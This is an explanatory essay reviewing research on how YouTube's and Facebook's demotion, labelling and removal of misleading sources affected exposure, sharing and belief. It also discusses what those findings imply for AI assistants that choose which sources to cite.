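# What evidence on search and recommendation demotion teaches about AI assistants filtering sources

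## Demotion, labels, demonetization and exclusion: what they do and how they are measured

Since the late 2010s, the largest online services that rank information have acted against sources they consider misleading or harmful. They rank these sources lower, attach warnings to them, stop paying them or exclude them. AI assistants, meaning chatbots and AI search features that read web pages and compose an answer, now make a similar selection every time they pick pages to read and cite. Researchers have measured the effects on platforms for years, but there is less evidence on assistants, and it is more recent.

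Suppose someone has heard that a strict diet cures cancer and wants to know whether it does. A search engine returns a ranked list. The company selling the diet may appear above the cancer hospital, or on the third page, where few people go. The engine may also show a notice above the results or leave the seller's page out of its index. On a video service, the same person may never type the question. After they watch one video about the diet, the service can recommend more of them, or something else, in the "up next" queue and on the homepage. An AI assistant runs its own searches, opens a handful of pages and writes a single answer with a few links. The seller's page can be dropped at any of these steps, and the reader has no list of further results in which to find it.

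### Four ways to act on a source

Demotion means showing a source or item lower, or less often, without removing it. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, meaning those that come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. One of its examples, videos "promoting a phony miracle cure for a serious illness", is close to the cancer diet. The videos stayed on YouTube and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's own subscribers, so the demotion narrowed only some of the routes to them. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend?*, traces how this practice spread across platforms and stresses its distinction between hosting an item and recommending it.

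Exclusion makes a source unavailable in a service. A service can exclude sources with a ban, a block list or an approved list, though an approved list also excludes every source that nobody has reviewed. A label puts a notice beside a source or claim but leaves its position unchanged. Demonetization withdraws advertising or platform payments from a source without changing what the audience sees.

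In practice, services combine these interventions. *A dual typology of social media interventions and deterrence mechanisms against misinformation* (Karami, 2025) gives the example of Twitter in 2020, which put warnings on some election posts and also disabled likes and plain retweets for them. Measuring the spread of those posts therefore captures the combined effect of both interventions. Karami also sorts interventions by how easily users notice them. Labels and account suspensions are easy to see, while demotion happens in the background, which makes it hard to contest or count.

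The EU's Digital Services Act, in the text that the Council of the EU issued in 2022, requires hosting services to give the affected user a statement of reasons when they demote an item for breaking the law or their own terms, just as they must when they remove it or cut off payments. The requirement does not list labels. Online platforms must also send these decisions to a public database. In an early sample from that database, *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) counted 55% removals, 25% demotions and 15% account suspensions. Those shares depend on the platforms' own reporting, which is poor in places. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but entered no fully automated decisions in the database.

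### Contested, false and illegal content

Arguments about filtering tend to treat illegal, false and contested content as the same thing. Under the Digital Services Act, illegal content is information that breaches EU law or the law of a member state, either in itself or through an activity it relates to. It may still be true. False content conflicts with the evidence, and most of it is legal, including the flat-earth videos that YouTube mentioned in its 2019 announcement. Contested content is material whose accuracy or acceptability people publicly dispute, and some of it will turn out to be right. Demoting contested sources will therefore sometimes push down the party with the better case, a risk that removing illegal ones does not carry.

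Platforms' own categories don't follow any of these distinctions. Facebook's published list of what it demotes includes clickbait, contest giveaways and recycled articles, which are low-quality but hardly a matter of public controversy. Each company's rules define what counts as "borderline", so the category changes whenever the company rewrites them. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, argued in 2018 that changing the rules to prohibit borderline material would only shift the problem, because people engage more with content the closer it comes to being prohibited, wherever the company draws the line. Gillespie doubts this explanation and notes that it lets Facebook treat demand for such content as natural and not its responsibility.

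### What an intervention can change

Exposure is how often people see or open an item. Engagement covers likes, shares, comments and clicks. Belief is what people think afterwards. Publisher behaviour is how sources respond, such as by softening their output, moving to another platform or closing. Success on one outcome is weak evidence of success on the others.

Researchers often use engagement as a substitute for exposure, because outsiders can see share counts but not what appeared on people's screens. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) measured exposure directly in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, using a browser extension that saved the search pages volunteers saw. In 2020, unreliable news sites appeared on 0.72% of the result pages shown to the average participant and made up 2.03% of the results they followed. The comparison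 is rough because the exposure figure counts whole pages, but clicks alone would have overstated how much unreliable news Google showed people.

Engagement can mislead in the other direction when a platform demotes something. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment run with Facebook's owner, Meta, on 23,377 consenting American users around the 2020 election. For three months Facebook demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the treated users' politics. These sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated group saw, against 53.7% in the control group. Total engagement with them fell too, but people became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw, so likes and comments alone would have understated the cut in exposure.

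The demotion was fairly strong but had no measurable effect on beliefs. The experiment tracked eight attitudes, including hostility between parties and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects as small as 0.12 standard deviations on each. However, it demoted like-minded sources in general, and most of their posts had nothing to do with politics. It also covered only the last weeks of a presidential campaign and the seven weeks after the vote, when many people had presumably made up their minds. It did not test what happens when a service demotes a single false claim about a medicine.

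*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, each with 100,000 users. The stronger version of the filter cut views of offensive posts by 95%, but users visited as often as before and wrote as many posts, including offensive ones. This is less surprising given that offensive posts made up fewer than one in a thousand of the posts users viewed, so even a 95% cut barely changed the feed. Nextdoor also didn't tell users when it had hidden their posts. The paper cites an earlier Facebook study in which deleting a comment and notifying its author reduced later rule-breaking, while silently hiding it did not. A news site that depends on traffic differs from a Nextdoor user because it can see its visitor numbers fall even if it gets no notice.

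### How researchers measure the effects

In an audit, a researcher repeatedly feeds a service chosen inputs, records the outputs and infers from them how the system behaves. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) does this with sock puppets, which are scripted accounts that imitate users. A researcher could audit an AI assistant by asking it the same questions many times and logging its citations. Audits need no help from the company, and they can show that on given days a service offered one source more than another to a given kind of user, but they rarely show why. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) observes that the great majority of audits work from outputs and reveal little about mechanisms. If a newspaper never appears in an assistant's citations, the cause may be a block list, a low search rank or the newspaper's refusal to give the assistant's software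 access. Audit findings also go out of date quickly and are hard to reproduce, according to *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026).

Another problem is that bots don't behave like people. Bots that blindly follow recommendations reach increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content, but real users' browsing records suggest that people mostly reach extreme content in other ways, such as from other websites. A simulation by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, suggests that this is because most users have little interest in niche material and skip it when it is recommended.

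*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) separates the effect of users' preferences from that of recommendations. Four bots watch the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One then watches that person's next 60 videos, while the other three choose from YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules. The difference between the first bot and the other three estimates what the person's own preferences added. With histories from 125 users, the bots that relied on recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing than the bots that copied the users. All the histories date from late 2021 onwards, so the comparison cannot show whether YouTube's 2019 changes caused this result.

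To judge a change of policy, researchers often use an interrupted time series. They measure something at regular intervals, such as a site's weekly share of links, and look for a break in its level or slope when the policy begins. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, recommend the method for interventions with a clearly defined starting point. Platforms do not always provide one. YouTube, for example, had been demoting borderline videos for some months before it announced the policy. Outside events can also change the series. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a month-by-month model to Italian political and news debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. In every month except March 2020,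 when Covid broke out in Italy, the model did better than simply repeating the previous month's figures. A researcher studying a policy that began that month would have had great difficulty separating its effect from that of the outbreak.

The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares how treated and untreated groups change over time. Suppose weekly visits to a demoted site fall from 1,000 to 600, while visits to similar sites that the platform left alone fall from 1,000 to 800. The general decline accounts for 200 of the 400 lost visits, and the other 200 are the estimated effect of the demotion. *Are We in Control?*, a simulation study of such designs, describes the untreated group as a real-world stand-in for what would have happened without the treatment. The estimate therefore relies on the two groups moving in parallel had there been no demotion, and *Republished: How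 to study improvement interventions* warns that suitable comparisons are often hard to find. Rankings add to the difficulty because demoting one site moves others up, and if the comparison sites are among them, the estimate will overstate the demotion's effect. Without platform data, researchers may also have to guess which sites the platform treated, and when.

A randomised experiment assigns the changed ranking to people at random, so any later difference beyond chance variation comes from the change. It gives the strongest evidence of cause, but on the big platforms it usually needs the company's consent. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, call collaborations with platforms rare, ad hoc and highly selective, and note that platforms seldom disclose their many internal experiments. Stray, Baker and Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2026), in *The Prosocial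 Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to reorder people's Facebook, X and Reddit feeds without the platforms' involvement. Of 17,095 people who installed it, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and all of them used social media on a desktop computer at least part of the time. Condom-Tibau and colleagues are hopeful about open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build and test their own feeds.

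Even a perfect experiment on viewers can barely measure how publishers respond to demotion. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States when Nyhan and colleagues ran their experiment. A page that loses part of its reach among a few thousand of them has no reason to change anything and probably cannot notice the loss. Publishers may respond to a demotion applied to everyone, but researchers then have to measure the effect with time series and comparison groups.

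### How much exposure a source loses

A cut on one route sounds larger than it is, because audiences have other routes. Let r be the share of a source's exposure that comes through one route, such as a platform's recommendations. Let d be the proportion by which the service cuts that route, and s the fraction of the loss that returns elsewhere, which is substitution. Then:

Fall in total exposure = r × d × (1 − s)

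As an invented example, suppose a site gets 40% of its exposure through recommendations (r = 0.4), the platform cuts that exposure by 70% (d = 0.7), and a quarter of the lost views return through search, direct visits or another platform (s = 0.25). Of every 100 views, the site loses 28 and regains 7, so its total exposure falls by 21%. If three quarters of the lost views returned, total exposure would fall by only 7%.

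As long as s is not negative, total exposure cannot fall by more than r, however much the service cuts. If publicity about the cut attracts more people than the cut turned away, s is greater than 1 and exposure rises. The value of s also depends on whose loss is counted. When a viewer moves from a demoted channel to a similar one, the demoted channel loses that viewer, but the move does nothing for the viewer's health.

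Companies tend to publish only d. By late 2019, YouTube was reporting that Americans' watch time of borderline and harmfully misleading videos from recommendations to non-subscribers had dropped by an average of 70%. That figure covers only one route to the videos, and Gillespie adds that outsiders can hardly check it, since YouTube decides which videos count. Researchers can partly estimate r from browsing records, and those that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues discuss suggest that r is often small for extreme content. To measure s, researchers have to follow the same people off the service. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that users who saw less like-minded content on Facebook may have looked for it elsewhere, but records of activity on Facebook can't show how many did.

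## YouTube's 2019 cut in recommendations of borderline videos

On 25 January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend borderline videos less often. It expected the change to affect less than 1% of the videos on its site, beginning with a very small set in the United States. Search results and recommendations to subscribers were exempt, so the change only made people less likely to come across videos they hadn't searched for from channels they didn't subscribe to.

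YouTube bases the demotion on the judgements of human evaluators. It said in 2021 that they assess, among other things, whether a video is inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant or potentially harmful. Each video they review gets up to nine opinions, and doctors advise on videos about medical treatments. YouTube then trains machine-learning models on these judgements and uses the models to assess videos across the site. By March 2021, according to a YouTube fact sheet, the demotion covered every market where the company operates.

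### The company's own figures

The first result came in June 2019, when YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that American views of these videos from recommendations had fallen by over 50%. In December, *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* gave the 70% figure, which counts watch time instead of views and excludes recommendations to subscribers. According to a footnote, it compares a 28-day average ending on 14 October 2019 with the level in January, when YouTube first took action.

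YouTube published neither the hours of watch time behind the 70% figure nor a list of the videos, so nobody outside the company can recalculate it. It is also unclear whether the company tracked the same videos throughout. If it did, some of the fall may have happened anyway, since most videos lose viewers over time. If it kept adding videos as its models improved, the January and October figures cover different sets of videos. Without a comparison group, readers also cannot tell how much of the fall came from the demotion and how much from a general loss of interest in the subject.

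YouTube's longer-term target is undemanding. The company wants views of borderline videos that come from recommendations to stay below 0.5% of all views on the site. In December 2019, it said that all viewing of such videos in the United States, however people reached them, made up "a fraction of 1%" of watch time. A target that close to the size of the whole category would allow YouTube to recommend these videos a good deal.

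### The Berkeley audit

For *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (2020), Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid collected YouTube's recommendations every day between October 2018 and February 2020. Their software took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 popular news and information channels and recorded the first 20 videos that YouTube suggested watching next. They kept each day's 1,000 most recommended videos, which gave them over 8 million recommendations.

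A text classifier used each video's title, description, tags, transcript and top comments to estimate how likely the video was to promote a conspiracy theory. The researchers trained the classifier on 542 conspiracy videos and 568 others. In a test on 340 hand-sorted videos, 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86% of the conspiratorial videos. To allow for its mistakes, the researchers weighted each flagged video by its score, so a video with a score of 0.75 counted as three quarters of a recommendation.

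At the peak in late 2018, nearly 10% of the recommendations were conspiratorial. The share fell steadily from April 2019 and briefly reached 3% around the start of June, about 70% below the peak, before rising again. MIT Technology Review reported a drop of about 70% by May that later shrank to 40%. Those two figures appear to come from different series. The 70% drop is in the plain count of recommendations. The 40% drop is in a count that weights recommendations shown beside popular videos more heavily, and it compares the end of the study with the time of YouTube's announcement. The rebound was therefore clearest in the recommendations that the most people would see.

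Much of the change was in which channels YouTube recommended. Ten channels had supplied more than 20% of all conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019, and afterwards they supplied less than 0.5%. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from under 0.5% to 25%. Faddoul and colleagues suspect that YouTube had in effect whitelisted these larger channels. Classifier error could explain some of the increase, though, because viewers' comments carried about half the weight in a video's score. A sober programme about UFOs could be scored as conspiratorial if it attracted excitable commenters.

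The reduction also varied by subject. The researchers found few recommendations of videos on the three subjects that YouTube had named in January (miracle cures, the flat earth and 9/11) and none of videos promoting conspiracy theories about the new coronavirus. YouTube continued to recommend videos claiming that aliens built the pyramids or that climate change is a hoax. The researchers took this as evidence that the choice of what to demote depended more on policy than on technical ability.

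In a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald, a YouTube spokesman objected that the researchers had collected recommendations without logging in, which is not how most people use the site. He also called their list of channels subjective and unrepresentative of what is popular. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who reviewed the work at the newspaper's request, thought logged-out data were a valid way to track the rate of conspiracy recommendations over time but not a basis for conclusions about the effect on users. That seems right, since the lack of logged-in data limits what the audit can show about any one viewer's recommendations but does not explain why the logged-out rate fell and then rose.

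The audit's 70% and YouTube's 70% measure different things, so the audit doesn't confirm YouTube's figure. YouTube counted the minutes Americans spent on videos it had classed as borderline or harmfully misleading, whereas the audit counted recommendations, watched or not, of videos that an outside classifier labelled as conspiracy theories. The figures also cover different dates. The audit's low point came around the start of June, when YouTube was reporting a fall of just over 50%, and the audit's rate had rebounded by the autumn weeks that YouTube's 70% is based on. Both sources show that YouTube cut these recommendations substantially in 2019, but they differ on how large the cut was by the end of the year. Both also measure the fall from a high point, since the audit found a boom in conspiracy recommendations just before YouTube's announcement, and part of that boom might have faded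 anyway.

### Sharing on Twitter and Reddit

A demoted video can still spread through links on other sites. Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2021), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, looked for this in 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit posts from the four months on either side of the announcement. With an interrupted time series, they followed links to four sets of videos:

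- 6,752 conspiracy videos that the Berkeley audit had identified;
- about 86,000 videos, of every kind, from the 80 channels that had produced the most of those conspiracy videos;
- about 41,000 videos from the "Alternative Influence Network", a researcher's list of reactionary political channels;
- about 790,000 videos from mainstream news channels, as a comparison.

After the announcement, sharing of the conspiracy videos fell by about 0.7% a day on both sites, and sharing of the reactionary channels' videos fell by about 0.3% a day. Sharing of mainstream news rose. On the face of it, YouTube's cut in recommendations also reduced the videos' circulation elsewhere.

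It would be an overstatement to call that established.

A video could enter the list of conspiracy videos only if YouTube had recommended it often enough for the audit to pick it up. Once YouTube recommended fewer of them, fewer new ones joined the list, so links to listed videos would have dwindled even if people shared as many conspiracy videos as before. This selection problem doesn't affect the reactionary channels, but a Queensland University of Technology report that Buntain and colleagues cite found that these channels' share of recommendations dropped from 7.8% to 0.4% in mid-February 2019, three months before sharing visibly declined in mid-May.

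Links to videos from the 80 conspiracy-heavy channels rose by about 16% on Reddit after the announcement and did not change significantly on Twitter. Buntain and colleagues suggest that the channels may have toned down their output and deleted their worst videos, or that YouTube may have replaced the demoted videos in its recommendations with milder ones from the same channels. In the second case, the demotion would have moved viewers to the milder videos. The study counted links, not views, so it cannot show how many people watched the demoted videos or the milder ones.

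### How people reach extreme channels

How much a cut in recommendations can achieve depends on how viewers reach the videos. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used the desktop browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019, mostly from before the demotion. The page open immediately before a far-right video was outside YouTube in 41% of cases, another YouTube video in 36%, the YouTube homepage in 8%, a channel page in 7% and a search in 6%. These shares probably understate the role of recommendations somewhat, because the researchers could not track people's movement between open tabs.

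In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) also collected people's subscriptions and the recommendations on their screens, which those records lacked. From July to December 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension record their activity. The researchers used expert lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as white supremacist ones, and "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. The alternative category is broad, and its most prominent channel was Joe Rogan's.

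Only 6% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on those videos. Of the views of extremist channels, 55% came from subscribers to the channel being watched, and 85% came from people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel. Similarly, 93% of the views of alternative channels came from people who subscribed to at least one alternative channel. About half of all views of both kinds of channel came from links outside YouTube.

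YouTube recommended alternative channels' videos mostly to people who were already interested in them. Beside a video from an alternative channel, 48% of the suggestions were for more alternative videos, but such suggestions were very rare beside mainstream news or ordinary videos. Only 3% of participants followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without already subscribing to a channel of that type. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found a similar pattern in their later experiment with counterfactual bots. When a bot with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage.

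This evidence does not show that recommendations were harmless before 2019. Chen and colleagues note that some subscribers in their study may have found these channels through earlier recommendations. Because their data begin after the change, the researchers cannot tell whether YouTube fixed a problem or whether the problem was small to begin with.

### How much viewing the cut could remove

We can use these studies to apply the exposure formula roughly, in which total exposure falls by r × d × (1 − s). The 2016–2019 records suggest that r, the share of viewing that arrives through the affected route, is about 0.44 if every far-right view that followed another video or the homepage counts as recommended. If d is YouTube's own figure of 70% and there is no substitution (s = 0), total viewing falls by 0.44 × 0.7, or 31%.

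That r is too high for this policy, which did not limit recommendations to subscribers. In the 2020 data, 45% of views of extremist channels came from people who did not subscribe to the channel. If the same proportion held for recommended views, r would be about 0.20 and the fall 14%. If a quarter of the lost views came back by other routes, the fall would be about 10%. The inputs come from different years, and far-right channels differ from YouTube's borderline category, so these are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. Still, a 70% cut in viewing through recommendations plausibly reduced all viewing by between a tenth and a third.

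YouTube's own statements are consistent with a wide range of values for the share of borderline videos' views that came from recommendations before the cut. In 2021 it said that these videos got most of their views from other platforms linking to YouTube. Techdirt's *The Whole YouTube Radicalizes People Story Doesn't Seem To Have Much Evidence* notes that YouTube later reworded this to say that most views came from "sources other than non-subscribed recommendations", which also include searches and subscriptions. The reworded statement describes views after the cut. A channel that had received three quarters of its views from such recommendations would, after losing 70% of those views, get slightly less than half of its remaining views that way.

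Total viewing may also be the wrong measure of success. In 2020, subscribers to alternative channels watched them for an average of 62 minutes a week, against 0.2 minutes for non-subscribers who watched them. A policy that doesn't affect subscribers' viewing will barely reduce the total, but it could still keep many people from a first encounter. Even rare recommendations reach many people. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, a 2023 study, found that problematic channels made up at most 2.5% of recommendations, yet over 32% of users encountered them. Fewer first encounters could mean fewer subscribers years later, an effect that a formula for a single point in time leaves out.

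### The policy since 2021

In February 2022 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, acknowledged that demoted videos still got views through websites that linked to or embedded them (Tubefilter, 2022). According to Input, Mohan considered reducing those views by disabling the share button on such videos or breaking their links. Either step would have moved the policy from demotion towards exclusion.

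YouTube has since become more lenient about bans. In September 2025 its parent, Alphabet, told the US House Judiciary Committee that creators could return if YouTube had banned them for repeatedly breaking Covid-19 and election rules that were no longer in force. The following month YouTube began a pilot that lets some banned creators apply for a new channel. Neither step ended the demotion of borderline videos, so a returning creator may be free to publish but still get few recommendations. A new channel also starts without subscribers, the audience that the 2019 policy did not affect.

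## Facebook's demotion of repeat offenders, fact-checked posts and news

YouTube used its own evaluators and models to decide which videos to demote, while Facebook left the first judgement to outside fact-checkers. Because the fact-checkers publish their verdicts, researchers can work out roughly which sources Facebook should have demoted, and when, without the company's help. Facebook has also removed vaccine misinformation outright and, for almost four years, demoted all news. These three policies affected the audience very differently.

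### From a "False" rating to a demoted source

Facebook began working with fact-checking organisations in December 2016. Its owner, now called Meta, accepts only partners that the International Fact-Checking Network has verified or that belong to a European equivalent, according to *Community Notes* (2025), a study of how volunteers' corrections draw on professional ones. The rule had four steps:

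1. A fact-checker picks a claim, which may come from users' reports, Facebook's own software or the fact-checker's own reading, and publishes an article with a rating such as "False".
2. Facebook puts a warning on the post, links to the article and shows the post to fewer people. Its software looks for copies of the claim and labels them too.
3. The page, group or account that posted the claim gets a strike, and so does a website if the false article is its own.
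4. After two strikes in 90 days, Facebook treats the source as a repeat offender and demotes everything it posts, including posts that nobody has checked. For a website, this means every Facebook post that links to it.

The matching software applied each verdict to many copies of a post. Meta's American partners published roughly 300 fact-checks in January 2020, and Facebook labelled about 180 million pieces of content that year. These figures come from *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary by Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney. Columbia Journalism Review's *Five Days of Facebook Fact-Checking* found that the software also missed many copies.

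Meta has not disclosed exactly how it demotes a post, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. The threshold of two strikes in 90 days is known only because a Facebook employee mentioned it to a journalist. A group's administrator could cancel a strike by deleting the post, and the owner of a page or website could cancel one by adding a correction.

### What repeat offenders lost

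In *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites*, Vincent, Théro and Shabayek (2022) had no list of Facebook's repeat offenders, so they reconstructed one from fact-checkers' verdicts. They counted a source as a repeat offender whenever it had at least two "false" links within the previous 90 days. They then compared its engagement per article or post in those periods with its engagement the rest of the time. The median change was a 41% fall for 275 websites with widely shared false articles, a 47% fall for another 168 websites, mostly with small audiences, and a 31% fall for 138 groups.

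A second way of identifying demoted groups gave a smaller estimate. Facebook notified administrators when it demoted their group, and some shared the notice with members. In the 30 days after the notice, these groups' engagement per post fell by a median of 16%. Groups that complain publicly may not be typical, and the calculation doesn't include a comparison with groups that weren't demoted.

The timing of the drop is the best evidence that demotion caused it. Facebook announced in September 2020 that it would extend the rule to groups, but nearly all the notices date from late February 2021 or later. An earlier study by Théro and Vincent, covering 2019 and 2020, found that pages temporarily lost about half their engagement per post after sharing misinformation twice, while groups lost none. If groups had lost engagement simply because fact-checkers had discredited them, the drop should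 have appeared in those years too.

All these figures count likes, shares and comments, because the researchers could not see how many people viewed a post. The figures probably understate the loss of views, since users may have reacted more readily to the demoted posts they still saw, as users did in the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues. Vincent and colleagues worked from an incomplete set of verdicts, so they must have counted some penalised weeks as normal ones.

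Total daily engagement with the repeat-offender groups, however, showed no trend during 2021. For websites, total engagement fell from mid-2020, but it fell in the same way on Twitter, which had no partnership with fact-checkers. These totals suggest that sources recovered, but they don't prove that the rule failed, because they mix demoted and normal periods and a temporary penalty would not produce a steady decline anyway. The groups also did not become more careful. Among their posts with links, the median share that led to low-credibility sites was 10% both before and after the notice.

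### What users saw, and what they believed

Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, could count views because they worked with Meta. They defined untrustworthy sources as those with at least two strikes. In 2020 these sources supplied 1.1% of what the median American user saw on Facebook, but 23% of users accounted for nearly 80% of the exposure. Most of the exposure came from sources that people had chosen to follow, according to *STUDY* (2026), a report on the research in the trade magazine AdNews.

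From September to December 2020, the researchers reduced posts from these sources in the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. Exposure in the feed fell by about 70%, but average daily views on Facebook fell by only 54%, from 5.6 to 2.6, presumably because people also saw such posts outside the feed. The researchers tracked ten outcomes on each platform, including belief in false claims and trust in the media, and found no measurable change in any of them. This held even for people who had seen the most from these sources, though the estimates for them are less precise.

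Three fewer posts a day, out of roughly 250, is a small change. The control group's feed was also already filtered. Meta introduced 63 emergency election measures from around early November, and its normal ranking already reduced the visibility of untrustworthy sources. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* summarises a companion experiment in which a purely chronological feed raised these sources' share by more than two thirds. The first experiment therefore tested an addition to existing reductions, and it provides little evidence about what happens when a platform drops them all.

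It also left out misleading posts from sources with clean records, which may be the larger problem. According to one estimate in the UTS commentary, misleading content about Covid vaccines that fact-checkers never flagged had 46 times the total impact of the content they flagged.

### Eighteen months inside a fact-checking team

A strike against a source begins with a fact-check of a single story. In *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, Cagé, Gallo and colleagues (2025) measured how such a check affects the story's circulation. From December 2021 to June 2023, one of the researchers worked as a fact-checker in the French unit of Agence France-Presse (AFP), a news agency and Meta partner. He recorded the origin, topic and spread of 944 dubious stories that the team considered. AFP checked some and dropped others, for instance because it lacked time or conclusive evidence. The dropped stories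 served as the comparison group.

Fact-checking reduced a story's circulation on Facebook by about 8%, and the whole effect came from stories that fact-checkers rated "False". Fact-checking also more than doubled the deletion of posts about the story, and users whose posts appeared in checked stories became less likely to share misinformation later.

A dropped story may differ from a checked one in ways that affect its spread. For example, a rumour that nobody can settle may circulate for longer than one that a reporter can quickly refute. Cagé and colleagues partly address this with a second comparison, between posts within the checked stories.

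The 8% reduction is not directly comparable with the 41% that websites lost, because Vincent and colleagues measured sources that Facebook had singled out, whereas the AFP figure covers a whole story, including posts that Facebook's software never matched to the fact-check. If the software found a fifth of the posts about a story, and the warning and demotion cut the circulation of those posts by 40%, the story as a whole would lose 8%. Delay also shrinks the measured reduction, because a correction cannot undo earlier sharing. Columbia Journalism Review cites an earlier finding, by the newsletter Popular Information, that most of Facebook's fact-checks came far too late to matter.

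Cagé and colleagues credit most of the reduction to users, who deleted posts and afterwards shared less misinformation, rather than to Facebook's demotion. Critics say that fact-checking suppresses speech, but that criticism is weaker if users withdraw the claims themselves.

But a "False" rating brought the warning, the demotion and the strike together, so an effect confined to "False" stories fits either explanation. The deletions are also ambiguous, because Facebook notified group administrators that deleting false information would help restore the group's reach. Someone who deletes a post for that reason is responding to the threat of demotion and may still believe the claim. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the author or Facebook took a post down.

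Deletion may also be too rare to explain the effect. If 5% of posts disappeared and 2% would have disappeared anyway, the extra deletions removed 3% of posts. They could account for an 8% fall in circulation only if the deleted posts were much more popular than the rest.

The change in later sharing on Facebook can be compared with what happened on X, where volunteers write corrections called community notes that don't count towards a penalty like Facebook's. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports that people who received such a correction went on posting misleading content about as often as before. This suggests that Facebook's users were reacting to the penalty as well as to the correction, although X differs from Facebook in many other ways. Users' reactions probably contributed to the 8%, but they were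 reactions to a system that included demotion. To separate the effects of warnings and demotion, Meta would have had to attach warnings to randomly chosen posts without demoting them.

### Removing vaccine misinformation

During the pandemic Facebook went beyond demotion. On 3 December 2020 it announced that it would remove false claims about Covid vaccines, along with accounts that repeatedly posted them, and in February 2021 it extended the policy to vaccines in general. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023) followed 216 public pages and 100 public groups devoted to vaccines through February 2022. It compared weekly posts and engagement with the trend from the year before the policy.

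By the end of the study period, Facebook had removed 65 of the 206 antivaccine pages and groups. Antivaccine pages had 51% fewer posts than expected from the earlier trend, and antivaccine groups had 68% fewer.

Engagement did not fall with them. In antivaccine groups, it was 33% above the trend (95% confidence interval: 5% to 69% above). On antivaccine pages, it was 27% below, but the interval runs from 72% below to 90% above, which is too wide to show whether engagement was above or below the trend. The finding that engagement held up therefore depends mainly on the groups.

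Fifteen of the 110 provaccine pages and groups had also disappeared by the end of the study. Provaccine pages had 28% fewer posts and 22% less engagement than expected. The study does not establish why. Facebook may have mistaken posts that discussed false claims for posts that made them, and some pages may have closed for unrelated reasons. Antivaccine sources still lost considerably more, but judging the policy only by the number of antivaccine posts it removed overlooks the provaccine losses.

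Much of the antivaccine audience seems to have moved. Links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab, platforms with looser rules, became about three times as common in the antivaccine pages and groups. New groups appeared and shared the same links as older ones within seconds of each other. The researchers' simulation matched the data best if removals shifted demand to the remaining pages and groups without reducing it. In the exposure formula, this would put substitution (s) close to 1. The surviving material also got worse in some respects. The odds that a post in an antivaccine page alleged severe vaccine reactions rose by 41%.

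However, the vaccines became available in December 2020, the same month as the policy, so the previous year's trend could not account for the interest they aroused. Without the removals, antivaccine engagement might have risen much further. Provaccine groups offer a comparison, but there were only eight of them, and engagement did not rise significantly more in antivaccine groups than in provaccine ones. The study shows that removal did not push engagement below its earlier trend, but removal may still have limited the increase.

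### Demoting all news

From 2021 Facebook demoted reliable and unreliable news outlets alike, whereas its fact-checking rule applied to particular sources. It announced the first tests of the news policy on 10 February 2021, had applied it worldwide by July 2022 and tightened it in April 2023. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) covers 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations from 2016 to February 2025. Average reactions per post fell 78%, from about 2,400 in the year before the policy to about 520 between June 2023 and April 2024, although the outlets did not post less.

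Over the same period, reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as Walmart's and the NFL's, rose by 78%. These pages are an imperfect comparison group because they may have gained from the demotion, but the fall in reactions to news is large enough to be convincing without them. The two sharpest drops also came close to when Facebook extended the demotion worldwide in 2022 and tightened it in 2023.

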